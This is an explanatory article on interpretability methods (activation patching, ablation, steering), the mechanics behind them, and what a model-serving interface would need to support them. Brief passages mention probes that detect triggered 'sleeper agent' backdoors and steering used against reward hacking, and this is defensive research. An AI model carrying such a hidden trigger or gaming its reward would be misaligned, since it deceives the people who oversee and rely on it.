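# Writing to a language model's activations during the forward pass: what patching, ablation and steering need from an interface

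## How a language model computes, and what it means to write to an activation

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and predicts what comes next. It does this through many layers of arithmetic, and the numbers that pass through those layers are its activations. Activation patching, ablation and activation steering overwrite or adjust some of these numbers partway through. The model then continues from the altered values, and the researcher observes how the output changes. Interpretability researchers, who study how models work on the inside, use patching and ablation to find out which parts of a model cause a given behaviour. Steering is more often used to push a model towards or away from a behaviour. These techniques usually leave the model's weights unchanged. The weights are the numbers that training produced, and they stay the same from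 one prompt to the next.

Patching, ablation and steering need an interface that accepts activation values as well as returning them. Most people reach the strongest models through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send text to the developer's servers and get text back. Commercial APIs gave no access to activations when *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) described the obstacles to research on large models. The values an interface would have to accept depend on how the model computes.

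### One forward pass

Given the prompt "The capital of Spain is", a language model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (here five, one per word). It then looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. A forward pass is one run of the model's layers over these vectors, which produces a score for each possible next token.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. In a transformer each token position has its own running total, the residual stream, and every layer reads that total, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the update in two steps:

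h′[layer] = h[layer − 1] + Attn(h[layer − 1])

h[layer] = h′[layer] + MLP(h′[layer])

Here h is the residual stream, Attn is the layer's attention module and MLP is its multi-layer perceptron. The equations omit layer normalisation, a rescaling step that real models also apply. Each component adds its output to the stream, so the stream at any layer equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier components. Overwriting the residual stream at one site therefore discards what all earlier layers added at that position, whereas overwriting a single component's output changes only one term of the sum.

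Attention moves information between positions. An attention module has several heads that run in parallel, and each head computes a query, a key and a value at every position, all shorter vectors. The head compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the values. At "is", a head might put most of its weight on "Spain" and so bring information about the country to that position. The MLP works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a larger set of numbers, called neurons, applies a nonlinear function to them, and shrinks the result back down. After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and "Madrid" should score highest.

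The direction of flow limits what an edit can affect. A change at "Spain" in layer 10 can affect "Spain" in later layers and, through attention, "is" in later layers. It can't affect "capital", which comes earlier in the prompt, or anything in the first nine layers. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues enforce the same limit in NNsight, their library for editing models, by ruling out any edit that needs a value from downstream of the place it writes to.

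A write can be very small. In one demonstration, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues gave Meta's open-weights model Llama-3.1-8B the prompt "The truth is the" and set three neurons in one MLP to 10 at the last token. This made the model produce "lie" instead of "truth".

### Prefill, decode steps and the KV cache

Each forward pass yields one new token, so the model has to run once for every token it generates. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activations at "Spain" stay the same however many tokens follow. The software that runs the model therefore stores the keys and values of processed tokens in a KV cache, and later passes read them from there instead of recomputing them.

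Generation has two phases, prefill and decode. In the prefill, the model processes the prompt, fills the cache and produces the first new token. Each later pass, called a decode step, processes only the newest token. That token's query attends to the cached keys and values, and the pass adds one entry per layer to the cache. *PrefillShare* (2026) writes a pass as a function F of the current input and the existing cache, so prefill is F(whole prompt, empty cache) and a decode step is F(one token, cache so far). A three-token answer to the Spain prompt takes one pass over five positions, then two passes over one position each.

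Li, Wang and Chen (2026) calculate in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* that the cache for a model with 70 billion parameters can need about 320 KiB per token, or 40 GiB for a prompt of 128,000 tokens. Because the cache is so large, there is pressure to reuse it. In a conversation with several turns, the serving software can keep the cache for the history and process only the newly appended tokens. *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) calls this append prefill. Li and colleagues also describe systems that let requests with identical openings share the same cached blocks, and they note that prefill may take more than one pass.

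Caching can determine whether an edit to an activation happens at all. From the first decode step, the model no longer computes a residual stream at "Spain" and uses only the keys and values cached from that position. An instruction to change position 4 therefore has something to act on during prefill but not during decode, when each pass processes only one position. If the software reuses the prompt's cache from an earlier request, no pass computes "Spain" and the edit silently does nothing. An edit that does run during prefill changes the keys and values that later layers cache, so it can keep influencing tokens generated in later passes.

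### Four kinds of access

With text-only access, a person sends prompts and receives replies. With read access, they also receive activations. With write access, they can change an activation during the forward pass so that later computation uses the changed value. Someone who holds the weights can do all of this on their own machines, and can also retrain the model, copy it or give it away.

An interface can let users write to a model's activations without letting them read those activations. For example, a developer could accept a vector from a user, add it to the activations and return only text. The weights would not have to leave the developer's servers.

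Policy papers usually classify access as black-, grey- or white-box instead, and these categories don't match the ones used here. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) define black-box access as queries and outputs, grey-box access as limited internal information, which can include neuron activations, and white-box access as full access, including weights. They add "de facto white-box" access, under which an auditor can run arbitrary processes on the model but can't copy its parameters. They say this level allows mechanistic interpretability and attacks on a model's internal state, while grey-box access does not.

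*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) draws roughly the same line between reading and writing, classing the observation of activations as grey-box and the ability to "view and change" internal states as white-box. But it counts some fine-tuning (further training on the evaluator's own data) as grey-box, whereas Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses grey-box to mean access to logs, prompts and records of tool use, but not to internals. Someone who reports having had "grey-box access" may therefore have seen activations or may not have.

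The schemes that do classify write access group it with other kinds of access. The *Expanding External Access* taxonomy puts changing an activation in the same tier as gradients (which measure how the output responds to small changes inside the model) and fine-tuning with a custom objective. Patching and steering with a ready-made vector need neither gradients nor fine-tuning, which is a reason to treat write access as something a developer could grant by itself.

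### Why reading isn't enough

Researchers usually read activations with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the text from the activations at one site. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the property, but the model may not use it. Barez and colleagues point out that a layer can carry leftover information that no later computation uses, and that a probe can also succeed by detecting something that merely tends to accompany the property.

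Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *pyvene*, a paper introducing a Python library for editing activations, used prompts of the form "Sarah walked because", which the model, Pythia-6.9B, continues with "he" or "she" according to the name. Probes for gender scored 100 percent at almost every layer and position they tried. They then tested the same sites by writing to them. They took a one-dimensional part of the activation from a prompt with a man's name, put it into the run on a prompt with a woman's name, and checked whether the pronoun switched. This worked at noticeably fewer sites, so the model was using gender in only some of the places where a probe could read it.

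A finer-grained experiment comes from Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They started with a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model, which they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. With a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an activation into many separate features, they ranked the features once by how closely each lined up with the probe and once by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responded to it. Only about 12 percent of the top features appeared on both lists. They then subtracted groups of features from the residual stream and let the model finish:

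- Removing features on both lists changed the answer on 13 to 27 percent of statements, depending on how many they removed.
- Removing features that only the probe favoured changed 6 percent, and random features 1 percent.
- The probe-only features moved the probe's own reading by far the most, a relative shift of 0.24 against 0.05 for the shared ones.

The exact size of the gap is uncertain. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked features on half the data and tested on the other half, the figures were 12.2 percent for shared features and 8.5 percent for probe-only ones, so the probe-only features had some effect too. The results also come from only one model and one task. But the order of the groups held across five repetitions, and nobody could have found it from the probe's weights alone.

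Writing to an activation can mislead a researcher. If a researcher removes some information and the behaviour doesn't change, the model may still have been using it, because a second pathway can carry the same information. A researcher can also write in a value that the model would never have produced. Barez and colleagues raise this problem with Patchscopes, which copies an activation into a new prompt and has the model put its content into words. The model may then be working in conditions it wasn't trained for.

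Reading activations is enough for some purposes. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. A simple probe distinguished triggered inputs from untriggered ones, scoring over 99 percent on a standard measure of separation. A probe used as an alarm only has to detect triggered inputs, so its builders don't need to show that the model uses the signal.

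### Describing an edit

Someone who has write access still has to say exactly what to change. Five choices settle it: the site, the token position, the generation step, the operation and the payload, which is the data that the edit carries. In compact form,

h[layer, position] becomes f(h[layer, position], payload)

where f is the operation. Here h means the residual stream unless the text names another component, such as a single head's output. The generation step stays outside the formula and fixes the passes in which the rule applies. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, make a similar split: they index activations by layer, component and token position, and keep the steering function apart from where, when and how a researcher applies it.

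Position and step are separate choices, even though a model with a KV cache normally computes each position only once. "The last position" means the end of the prompt during prefill and the newest token during a decode step, so a hook (user code that runs when the model reaches a chosen site) aimed at the last position will make one edit or hundreds, depending on how long it stays switched on. *Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026) adds a vector only at the final prompt position, while *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) adds one at every token position during generation. Both are steering, and a reader who knew only the layer and the vector couldn't tell them apart.

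The operation matters just as much for an interface. Replacement ignores the current value. Addition shifts the current value by an amount known in advance. Projection removes whatever the activation has along some direction, so the size of the change depends on what is there. More elaborate functions depend on it too, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) gives a good one, the cap. With v a direction of length one and p the amount of the activation that lies along v, a cap at threshold τ is

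h becomes h − max(0, p − τ) v

which trims p down to τ when it is higher and otherwise does nothing. Suppose p is 5 at one token and 1 at the next. Adding −2v gives 3 and −1. A cap at 3 gives 3 and 1. Projecting out v gives 0 and 0. A user can send the vector −2v before the run begins, but the cap and the projection need p, which doesn't exist until the model reaches the site. An interface that accepts only a fixed vector to add therefore can't perform either of them in a single pass.

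Put side by side, the edits described so far look like this:

| Source | Site | Position and step | Operation | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues | three neurons in one MLP | last prompt token, prefill | replace | the number 10 |
| Tiwari and colleagues | residual stream, layer 20 | last prompt token, prefill | subtract chosen features at their current strength | feature directions |
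| *Strengthening Target-Language Features* | output of one chosen layer | last prompt token, prefill | add | steering vector |
| *From Behavior to Mechanism* | residual stream, layer 40 | every position during generation | add | scaled steering vector |
| *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* | layer 35 | every generated reasoning token, decode steps | add, cap or floor (a cap in reverse) | direction, plus a shift or threshold |

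Activation patching replaces h[layer, position] in one run with the activation from another run, usually on a different prompt, to test that activation's causal effect. Ablation removes what a site contributes to see what the model loses. It writes in a value such as zero or an average over many prompts, or projects out one direction. Steering changes activations along a chosen direction, most simply by adding a vector, to push the output towards some behaviour.

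The terms patching and ablation overlap. According to *What is activation patching?*, a documentation page for the Python library graphpatch, people tend to say patching when the new value comes from another run and ablation when it is more constant, though the two words are interchangeable in graphpatch.

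## Activation patching: copying activations from one prompt's run into another

An activation patching experiment starts with two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The capital of Spain is" and "The capital of Italy is". The grammar, language and type of question are the same, so any difference between the two runs comes from the country. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives this control as the main reason to patch activations rather than delete them. Deleting an activation removes everything it represents, such as that the text is English and that it concerns a place, whereas patching changes only what differs between the prompts. For example, if one prompt is "The Colosseum is in", patching from its Italian translation shows where the model represents the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" shows where it processes the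 landmark.

### The procedure

The prompt that supplies the activation is the source, and the prompt that receives it is the target. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

1. Run the model on the source prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the target prompt with no edit and record the scores of the two candidate answers.
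3. Run it on the target prompt again, but replace one activation with the stored one from the same layer and position. The later layers compute from the new value. Record the same two scores.

The researcher repeats step 3 for every site of interest, while steps 1 and 2 happen once per pair of prompts. The usual measure is the logit difference (LD), here the score of "Madrid" minus the score of "Rome". Zhang and Nanda normalise it by the gap between the two unedited runs:

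effect = (LD patched − LD target) / (LD source − LD target)

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means the target run now favours the source's answer as strongly as the source run did.

In an example with invented numbers, "Madrid" scores 18 and "Rome" 13 on the Spain prompt (the source), so LD is +5. On the Italy prompt (the target), "Madrid" scores 12 and "Rome" 16, so LD is −4. The gap between the two LDs is 9.

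| Residual stream written into the Italy run | LD patched | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| at the country's name, after layer 10 | +4.1 | 0.90 |
| at "is", after layer 10 | −3.7 | 0.03 |
| at the country's name, after layer 30 | −3.1 | 0.10 |
| at "is", after layer 30 | +3.2 | 0.80 |
| at "capital", after any layer | −4.0 | 0 |

In this made-up model, the information about the country is at the country's own token in layer 10. By layer 30, attention has moved most of it to "is", the position from which the model predicts the next word. The two prompts are identical up to and including "capital", and no position can attend to later ones, so the stored activation there equals the one it replaces and the row for "capital" has to be zero. A value clearly different from zero would mean that the edit was made in the wrong place.

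The experiment needs only prefill, since the answer scores come from the last prompt position. But the server has to recompute the prompt from the patched position onwards instead of reusing a cached copy.

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to probability because components add their outputs to the residual stream, so their contributions to the logits also roughly add up. A component that adds 2 to one token's logit might raise that token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting logits. The logit difference also cancels anything that raises the logits of both city names equally. However, a patch that breaks the model can appear to partly restore the answer. If a patch in the example leaves "Madrid" and "Rome" both with a logit of 10, the logit difference is 0 and the effect is 4/9, or 0.44, although the patch has transferred no information about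 Spain. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the answers' logits separately, so an interface should return both logits and not just their difference.

### Where the method comes from

Activation patching comes from causal mediation analysis, which statisticians use to estimate how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) explains the connection. If a researcher keeps the original input but gives one component the value it would have on another input, the change in the output is called the natural indirect effect through that component in mediation analysis.

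Jesse Vig and colleagues applied mediation analysis to language models in a 2020 study of gender bias. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used a variant called causal tracing to study how GPT models recall facts. They ran the same prompt with random noise added to the vectors of the subject's tokens, which disrupted the answer, and then restored activations from the run without noise. To support causal tracing, an interface must accept two edits in the same pass, the noise at the input and the restored activation at a later layer.

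Some researchers call activation patching an interchange intervention. The pronoun experiment with pyvene, described earlier, patched only one direction within the activation.

### Restoring an answer and breaking one

Researchers often use a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour they're studying, and a corrupted prompt, on which it doesn't. Denoising copies activations from the clean run into the corrupted run to test which ones are enough to restore the behaviour. Noising copies them the other way to test which ones the behaviour needs. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) compares denoising results with the unedited corrupted run and noising results with the unedited clean run. Both are the unedited target run, so the formula above works in either direction.

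Noising and denoising can lead to different conclusions about the same component. Heimersheim and Nanda explain this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there responds to the two words together. The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising finds the head, the neuron and both word vectors, because breaking any part of the circuit spoils the answer. Denoising finds only the neuron, because when the head's output is restored, the neuron still receives a random word where "Peace" should be. Restoring the neuron's output works because its clean value reflects everything upstream.

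Redundant components have the opposite problem, because when one is broken, the other still does the job. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a real case in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The test sentences name two people and then repeat one of the names, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Certain heads copy the right name to the end of the sentence, and when Wang and colleagues knocked these out, backup heads took over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite another study in which the backups made up for about 70 percent of the lost contribution, leaving 30 percent of the effect visible.

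To expose a redundant pair, a researcher has to break both members in the same pass, so the interface must accept a list of edits, which can be very long. Wang and colleagues' circuit for this task has 26 heads and covers 1.1 percent of the model's combinations of head and token position. To check that the circuit could do the task, they overwrote all the other combinations in one pass, using averages rather than activations from a single prompt. Zhang and Nanda made fewer edits at once. For factual recall they restored five neighbouring MLP layers at the last token of the subject, and for the name task they replaced one head's output at all positions.

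### Lining up two prompts token by token

A patch at position 4 makes sense only if position 4 has the same role in both prompts. This holds for Spain and Italy if each name is a single token. "New Zealand" takes at least two tokens, which moves "is" from position 5 to position 6 or later. Zhang and Nanda avoid the problem by swapping words only for others with the same number of tokens, and Wang and colleagues used only names that are one token long.

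*reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score answers, uses a cruder rule. It copies activations position by position until the shorter prompt ends. If the source is "The capital of New Zealand is" and the target is "The capital of Spain is", this rule writes the activation from "Zealand" onto "is". An interface can avoid this mismatch by letting the user choose the source and target positions separately, and so copy from "is" to "is".

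Matching the words doesn't always suffice, because activations can also carry information about word positions. In Wang and colleagues' circuit, four heads carry information about which name occurs twice, which keeps later heads from copying it. The researchers patched in these heads' activations from sentences with the same names but with the first two in reverse order. The right answer was the same in both versions, yet the average logit difference between the right and the wrong name fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the wrong name now had the higher logit on average. The heads were evidently passing on the position of the repeated name as well as its identity.

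The user also needs to know which tokens the model processed. Servers often wrap a prompt in extra tokens, such as a system prompt and markers for the user's turn, which shift the positions of the tokens that follow. If 26 tokens come before the user's text, the fourth token of that text is the thirtieth token of the model's input. An interface should accept a list of token ids, or at least return the ids it used, in order.

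The user should be able to request the answers' scores by token id, because "Madrid" with a space before it is usually a different token from "Madrid" without one. The server can return either logits or log-probabilities, since converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same amount from every token's score and leaves the difference between the two answers unchanged. Returning only the ten most likely tokens isn't enough, because the less likely answer may not be among them after a successful patch. Some researchers also measure how much the whole output distribution changes, which requires the server to return every token's score or compute the measure itself.

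### Path patching and why it freezes other components

An ordinary patch affects everything downstream. If a patch changes the output of a head in layer 5, heads in later layers read the changed residual stream and may change their own outputs. The final score combines the effects of all these routes. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to measure one route at a time.

A toy model from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues shows what this requires. It has two layers, each of which adds its output to the stream. The numbers here are invented. The input is 1, layer 1 adds twice what it reads, and layer 2 adds three times what it reads.

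- **Unedited:** layer 1 outputs 2, so the stream is 3. Layer 2 outputs 9, and the result is 12.
- **Ordinary patch:** replace layer 1's output with 0. The stream is now 1, layer 2 outputs 3, and the result is 4, a drop of 8.
- **Path patch:** replace layer 1's output with 0 and hold layer 2's output at its old value of 9. The result is 10, a drop of 2.

So layer 1 contributes 2 directly and 6 through layer 2. Measuring the direct part took two writes in one pass, because layer 2's output also had to be held at its old value, which is called freezing. Otherwise, layer 2 would have recomputed its output from the changed stream.

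In a real model there is much more to freeze. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads. For each sentence, Wang and colleagues made a second version with three unrelated names, and then needed four forward passes to measure the effect of one head (the sender) on another component (the receiver):

1. Run the version with unrelated names and store all activations.
2. Run the original sentence and store all activations.
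3. Run the original again with the sender's output taken from step 1 and the other 143 heads frozen at their outputs from step 2. The MLPs recompute. Record what reaches the receiver.
4. Run the original once more, write the recorded value into the receiver, let everything after it recompute, and measure the logit difference.

Step 3 writes to every head at every token position. Step 4 writes a value that doesn't exist until step 3 has run.

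Wang and colleagues used this procedure on direct routes to the output, averaging over more than 200 pairs of sentences. They found three name-copying heads that pushed the output strongly towards the right name and two heads that pushed against it. Zhang and Nanda used ordinary patching on single heads in the same task, scored the heads by logit difference, and detected only one of the three name-copying heads. They concluded that finding the full circuit takes path patching and a lot of manual inspection.

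Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended path patching to any set of routes and used it to test explanations of induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence. They worked with a small model that had two attention layers and no MLPs. They hypothesized that only a few routes matter for each of an induction head's inputs, and replaced the activations arriving by all other routes with ones from random text. On their scale, 0 percent means the explanation does no better than ignoring the induction heads, and 100 percent means the edited model's loss matches the original's on every example. The hypothesized routes scored 64 percent for the value input, 49 percent for the query and 53 percent for the key. Adding routes through heads that attend to their own position raised these scores to 86, 73 and 56 percent.

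Patching only a head's query, key or value input requires separate write access to each of the three, for every head. Writing to the residual stream would change all three at once, and would also affect every other head in the layer.

### Moving the data

Take a model with 80 layers and a residual stream 8,192 numbers wide, stored at 2 bytes per number. One vector takes 16 KB. For a prompt of 100 tokens, the residual stream after every layer comes to

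80 × 100 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 131 MB

A sweep that patches every layer at every position takes 80 × 100 = 8,000 patched runs, plus the two unedited ones. If the prompts first differ at token 60, patching earlier positions can't have an effect, so 3,280 patched runs are enough.

The output takes up almost no space if the server returns only two scores per run. If it returned a score for every token in a 128,000-token vocabulary, 8,000 runs would produce about 2 GB, far more than the activations.

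The stored activations can reach the patched run by three routes. In the simplest, the user downloads them after the source run and uploads one vector with each patched run. A full sweep for one prompt pair moves 131 MB in each direction, which would take about two seconds each way over the 60 MB/s link on which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested their remote service NDIF. For 200 prompt pairs, which require 1.6 million patched runs, the transfer is about 26 GB, or seven minutes, each way. Uploading is therefore practical for a sweep of the residual stream.

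Path patching can require much more data transfer. If each of the 80 layers has 64 heads, there are 5,120 possible senders. Freezing all heads takes another 131 MB per pass, so uploading the frozen values afresh for every sender would take about 670 GB for a single pair of prompts. Skipping heads in layers before the sender saves about half, because patching the sender can't change them.

A server can avoid this by keeping the activations and giving the user a handle, a short identifier for use in later requests. A patched run then needs only the handle, the layer and the position, and the frozen values can stay in the server's memory for the whole experiment. The user never has to see an activation, so this also works for users who have write access but not read access. But the server has to hold 131 MB per stored prompt and decide when to delete it.

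The third route is to run source and target in one batch, so that the model processes them side by side. Both pass through each layer together, so after layer 40 the source's activation is already in memory and the server can copy it into the target. A batch of one source, one unedited target and 100 patched copies covers every position at one layer, and 80 of these batches complete the sweep. The four runs of path patching also fit in one batch, because each needs only values that another run has already computed by that layer. But a batch can't copy from a later layer of the source to an earlier layer of the target, and the server has to keep the user's prompts in the same batch.

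| Route | What the user sends for each patched run | What the server stores between runs | Where the payload can come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload | a 16 KB vector per site | nothing | anywhere |
| Handle | identifier, layer, position | 131 MB per source prompt | an earlier run on that server |
| Shared batch | token ids and a list of copies | nothing | another prompt in the batch, at the same or an earlier layer |

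Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared the speed of NDIF, a system they built, with that of Petals. NDIF edits activations and computes the logit difference on the server, while Petals sends hidden states to the user's machine for editing and then back again. The two were about equally fast at ordinary inference, but NDIF was much faster at activation patching. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues had a stake in the result, but the similar speeds on ordinary inference suggest that most of the gap came from sending the hidden states back and forth.

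Baselines should come from the same hardware as the patched runs. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, ran the same unpatched model on two types of GPU and found that the log-probability difference between two answers shifted by up to 0.10 on individual items. A shift of that size would barely matter in the Spain example, where the gap is 9, but it would change the effect by 0.2 if the gap were 0.5. Laubrock therefore compared the affected patched runs only with unpatched runs from the same series. Running the patched and unpatched prompts in one batch provides a matching baseline automatically.

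### Patching between checkpoints

Patching can also compare two versions of a model, called checkpoints, on the same prompt. The token positions then match automatically, and the difference between the runs comes from training.

Laubrock used activation patching to study how fine-tuning improves a model's judgment of negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." He scored judgments by d′, which measures how well a model's preference for "True" over "False" separates true statements from false ones, with 0 as chance. On 100 pairs of statements, the base version of OLMo 2 7B, an open model, scored 0.34 and the fine-tuned version scored 3.09. He ran the fine-tuned version on each prompt, stored its residual stream after one layer, and wrote it into the base version's run at chosen positions. Writing only the activations at the statement's tokens after layer 12 raised the base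 version's score to 2.59, closing 82 percent of the gap. After layer 16, writing only those at the positions following the statement closed 97 percent of the gap.

The results differed in a second open model, Apertus 1.5 8B, where the statement's tokens never accounted for more than 23 percent of the gap and the positions after it accounted for 96 percent by layer 10. So fine-tuning changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement, whereas in Apertus most of the improvement appeared first at the positions after the statement. Two models are too few to show which pattern is more common, and the two others that Laubrock traced gave mixed results.

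Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, used the same design to study instruction following. They replaced one head's or one neuron's activation in the base model with its value in the instruction-tuned model, and normalised the result by the gap between the two models. Instruction following shows up over a whole reply rather than in the next word, so they scored each run by how closely the residual stream at a chosen site matched a direction associated with following instructions. To support this, an interface would need to accept that direction and return the similarity. They also copied weights between the models, because a component can look important in activation patching when it only gathers signals from earlier layers. Copying weights requires more than write access to activations.

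Laubrock had every checkpoint he used and ran them on university machines and a local workstation. Suppose instead that a remote server hosts only the base version, and a researcher has a privately fine-tuned version at home. The server can't produce the fine-tuned activations from any prompt, because they come from different weights. A handle would have nothing to refer to, and a shared batch runs every prompt through the same weights, so the researcher has to upload the activation tensor.

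The upload would be small. If a statement takes ten tokens and the residual stream is about 4,000 numbers wide, the activations for 200 statements take up about 16 MB for one layer and under 200 MB for Laubrock's 12 layers. The server would have to check the tensor's shape and number format. The researcher would need to know how the server numbers its layers, because writing a tensor one layer too early would produce a plausible but wrong result.

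Outsiders normally have no fine-tuned version of a closed model to take activations from, so they have nothing to upload. The developer would have to host both checkpoints and let users apply a handle made with one to a run of the other.

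## Mean, resample and directional ablation: what has to be written in place of the original

A researcher who ablates a component always has to choose a value to write in place of its output. Later layers read the residual stream whatever it contains, and leaving the output out of the sum is the same as adding zero.

If a(x) is the component's output on prompt x at some token position, the usual choices are:

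- zero ablation: a(x) becomes 0
- mean ablation: a(x) becomes [a(x1) + a(x2) + … + a(xN)] / N
- resample ablation: a(x) becomes a(x′), with x′ drawn at random from x1, x2, …, xN

The prompts x1 to xN make up the reference set.

Researchers use "resample ablation" in different ways. Heimersheim and Nanda list it as another name for activation patching, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses it for a value taken from a prompt's matched partner. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, reserve it for an independent random draw. An interface handles the two cases differently because the user names the source when it is a matched partner, while someone has to make and record a random draw.

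### A worked example

Suppose a component outputs 2.0, 2.2, 1.8 and 6.0 on the four prompts of a reference set, and the next step in the model computes max(0, x − 2.5), where x is the component's output. Without an edit, the next step returns 0, 0, 0 and 3.5, which average 0.875.

| Edit | Value written | Average of max(0, x − 2.5) | Average if the next step were x − 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0.875 | 0.5 |
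| zero | 0 | 0 | −2.5 |
| mean | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| resample | 2.0, 2.2, 1.8 or 6.0, with equal chance | 0.875 | 0.5 |

Mean ablation gives 0.5 because the component's average, 3.0, is above the threshold, although its values on three of the four prompts are below it. Resampling writes 6.0 a quarter of the time, so its average output is 3.5 / 4 = 0.875. The two results differ because the next step is nonlinear. In the last column the next step is linear, so the output for the average input equals the average of the outputs. Zero ablation still gives a different result there because the component's average isn't zero.

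Resampling reproduces the unedited average exactly but changes the computation. Before the edit, the fourth prompt gave 3.5 and the others gave 0. Afterwards, every prompt gives 0.875 on average. A researcher who received only the average over prompts would conclude that the component doesn't matter, so an interface should return a result for each prompt. One random draw also gives little information, because the standard deviation of a single result is about 1.5. It takes 100 draws to bring the error in the average down to 0.15.

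### What each replacement tests

Zero ablation shows how the model performs when the component adds nothing. A commenter in the forum thread *Would you ever really want mean ablation except as a cheaper approximation* recommends it for asking how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch. But zero may be a value the later layers have never received. The component in the example never outputs less than 1.8. Wang and colleagues point out that later components can come to rely on a component's average output as a constant offset. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) adds that zeroing a component irrelevant to the task can disturb later ones that do matter for it, which makes the irrelevant component look important.

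Mean ablation removes what varies across the reference set and keeps what is constant. A head's output averaged over "The capital of … is" for fifty countries can still carry the information that the prompt asks for a capital, but no longer which country's.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give an example where the mechanism is known in advance because a compiler produced the model's weights from a short program. At each position, the model reports what share of the characters so far are x's. One attention head uses only the position information in the input, which is the same for every text. Resampling leaves that information intact, so the model still works, whereas zeroing destroys it. The connection from the input to this head therefore counts as part of the mechanism only under zero ablation. Either result can be right,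 depending on whether working out positions counts as part of the task.

Researchers who ablate a component usually want to test whether it carries information that the task needs. Redwood Research's 2022 post *Causal Scrubbing* argues that resampling tests this most directly. Resampling writes a value that the component really produces, so the later layers receive nothing unusual, but the value no longer has any connection to the prompt.

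The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* illustrates the advantage of resampling over zero and mean ablation with a hypothetical model that normally relies on modules M1 and M2. The model has learned to use a spare module, M3, whenever M2 outputs zero. If M2's average output is also zero, both zero and mean ablation activate M3, the model does almost as well as before, and M2 appears to do nothing. Resampling replaces M2's output with a plausible but wrong value, so M3 stays inactive and performance drops.

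However, the drop now happens both because the model has lost the right information and because it has received wrong information. As the forum thread puts it, resampling biases the model towards some particular corrupt output. This makes resampling a strict test of the claim that a component is irrelevant, but a poor measure of how much a relevant component contributes.

### Choosing the reference set

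Two researchers can report a mean ablation of the same head but have written different values because they averaged over different prompts. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the reference distribution among the choices that studies often leave implicit.

Wang and colleagues chose the sentences for their mean ablation to remove the information that a name is repeated, which is most of what the model needs to solve the task. An average over their test sentences would still pass this information to later heads, so they averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, the kind they also used for path patching.

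The researcher also has to decide which tokens to average over. An average over all tokens yields one vector per site and works for prompts of any length, but it mixes verbs, names and punctuation. An average per position separates them only if the prompts have the same kind of token at each position. For example, position 4 is a name in "When Mary and John went" but the word "and" in "Then, Mary and John had". Wang and colleagues therefore took a separate average for each sentence template at each head and position.

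Li and Janson ran into a problem when averaging activations over prompts of unequal length. If only one prompt in the set has a twentieth token, the mean at position 20 is that prompt's own activation, so replacing the activation with the mean changes nothing. They fixed this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. When they applied zero ablation, they left the first position alone, because it holds a padding token that is identical in every sequence and that attention heads may attend to when nothing else in the text is relevant. An interface should therefore accept position ranges such as "all but the first".

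### Supplying the values

Li and Janson averaged over 20,000 samples. With 20 tokens per prompt and the 16 KB vectors of the earlier example, the activations for one layer would take up 6.6 GB and the 20 averages only 330 KB, so it makes sense for the server to do the averaging. It runs the reference prompts, keeps a running sum and a count for each position, and stores the result under a handle, so the user doesn't need read access. The server should keep the sum at a higher precision than the model's 16-bit numbers, because a 16-bit total soon becomes so large that adding another activation doesn't change it. Users should also be able to upload averages they have computed on their own copy of an open model.

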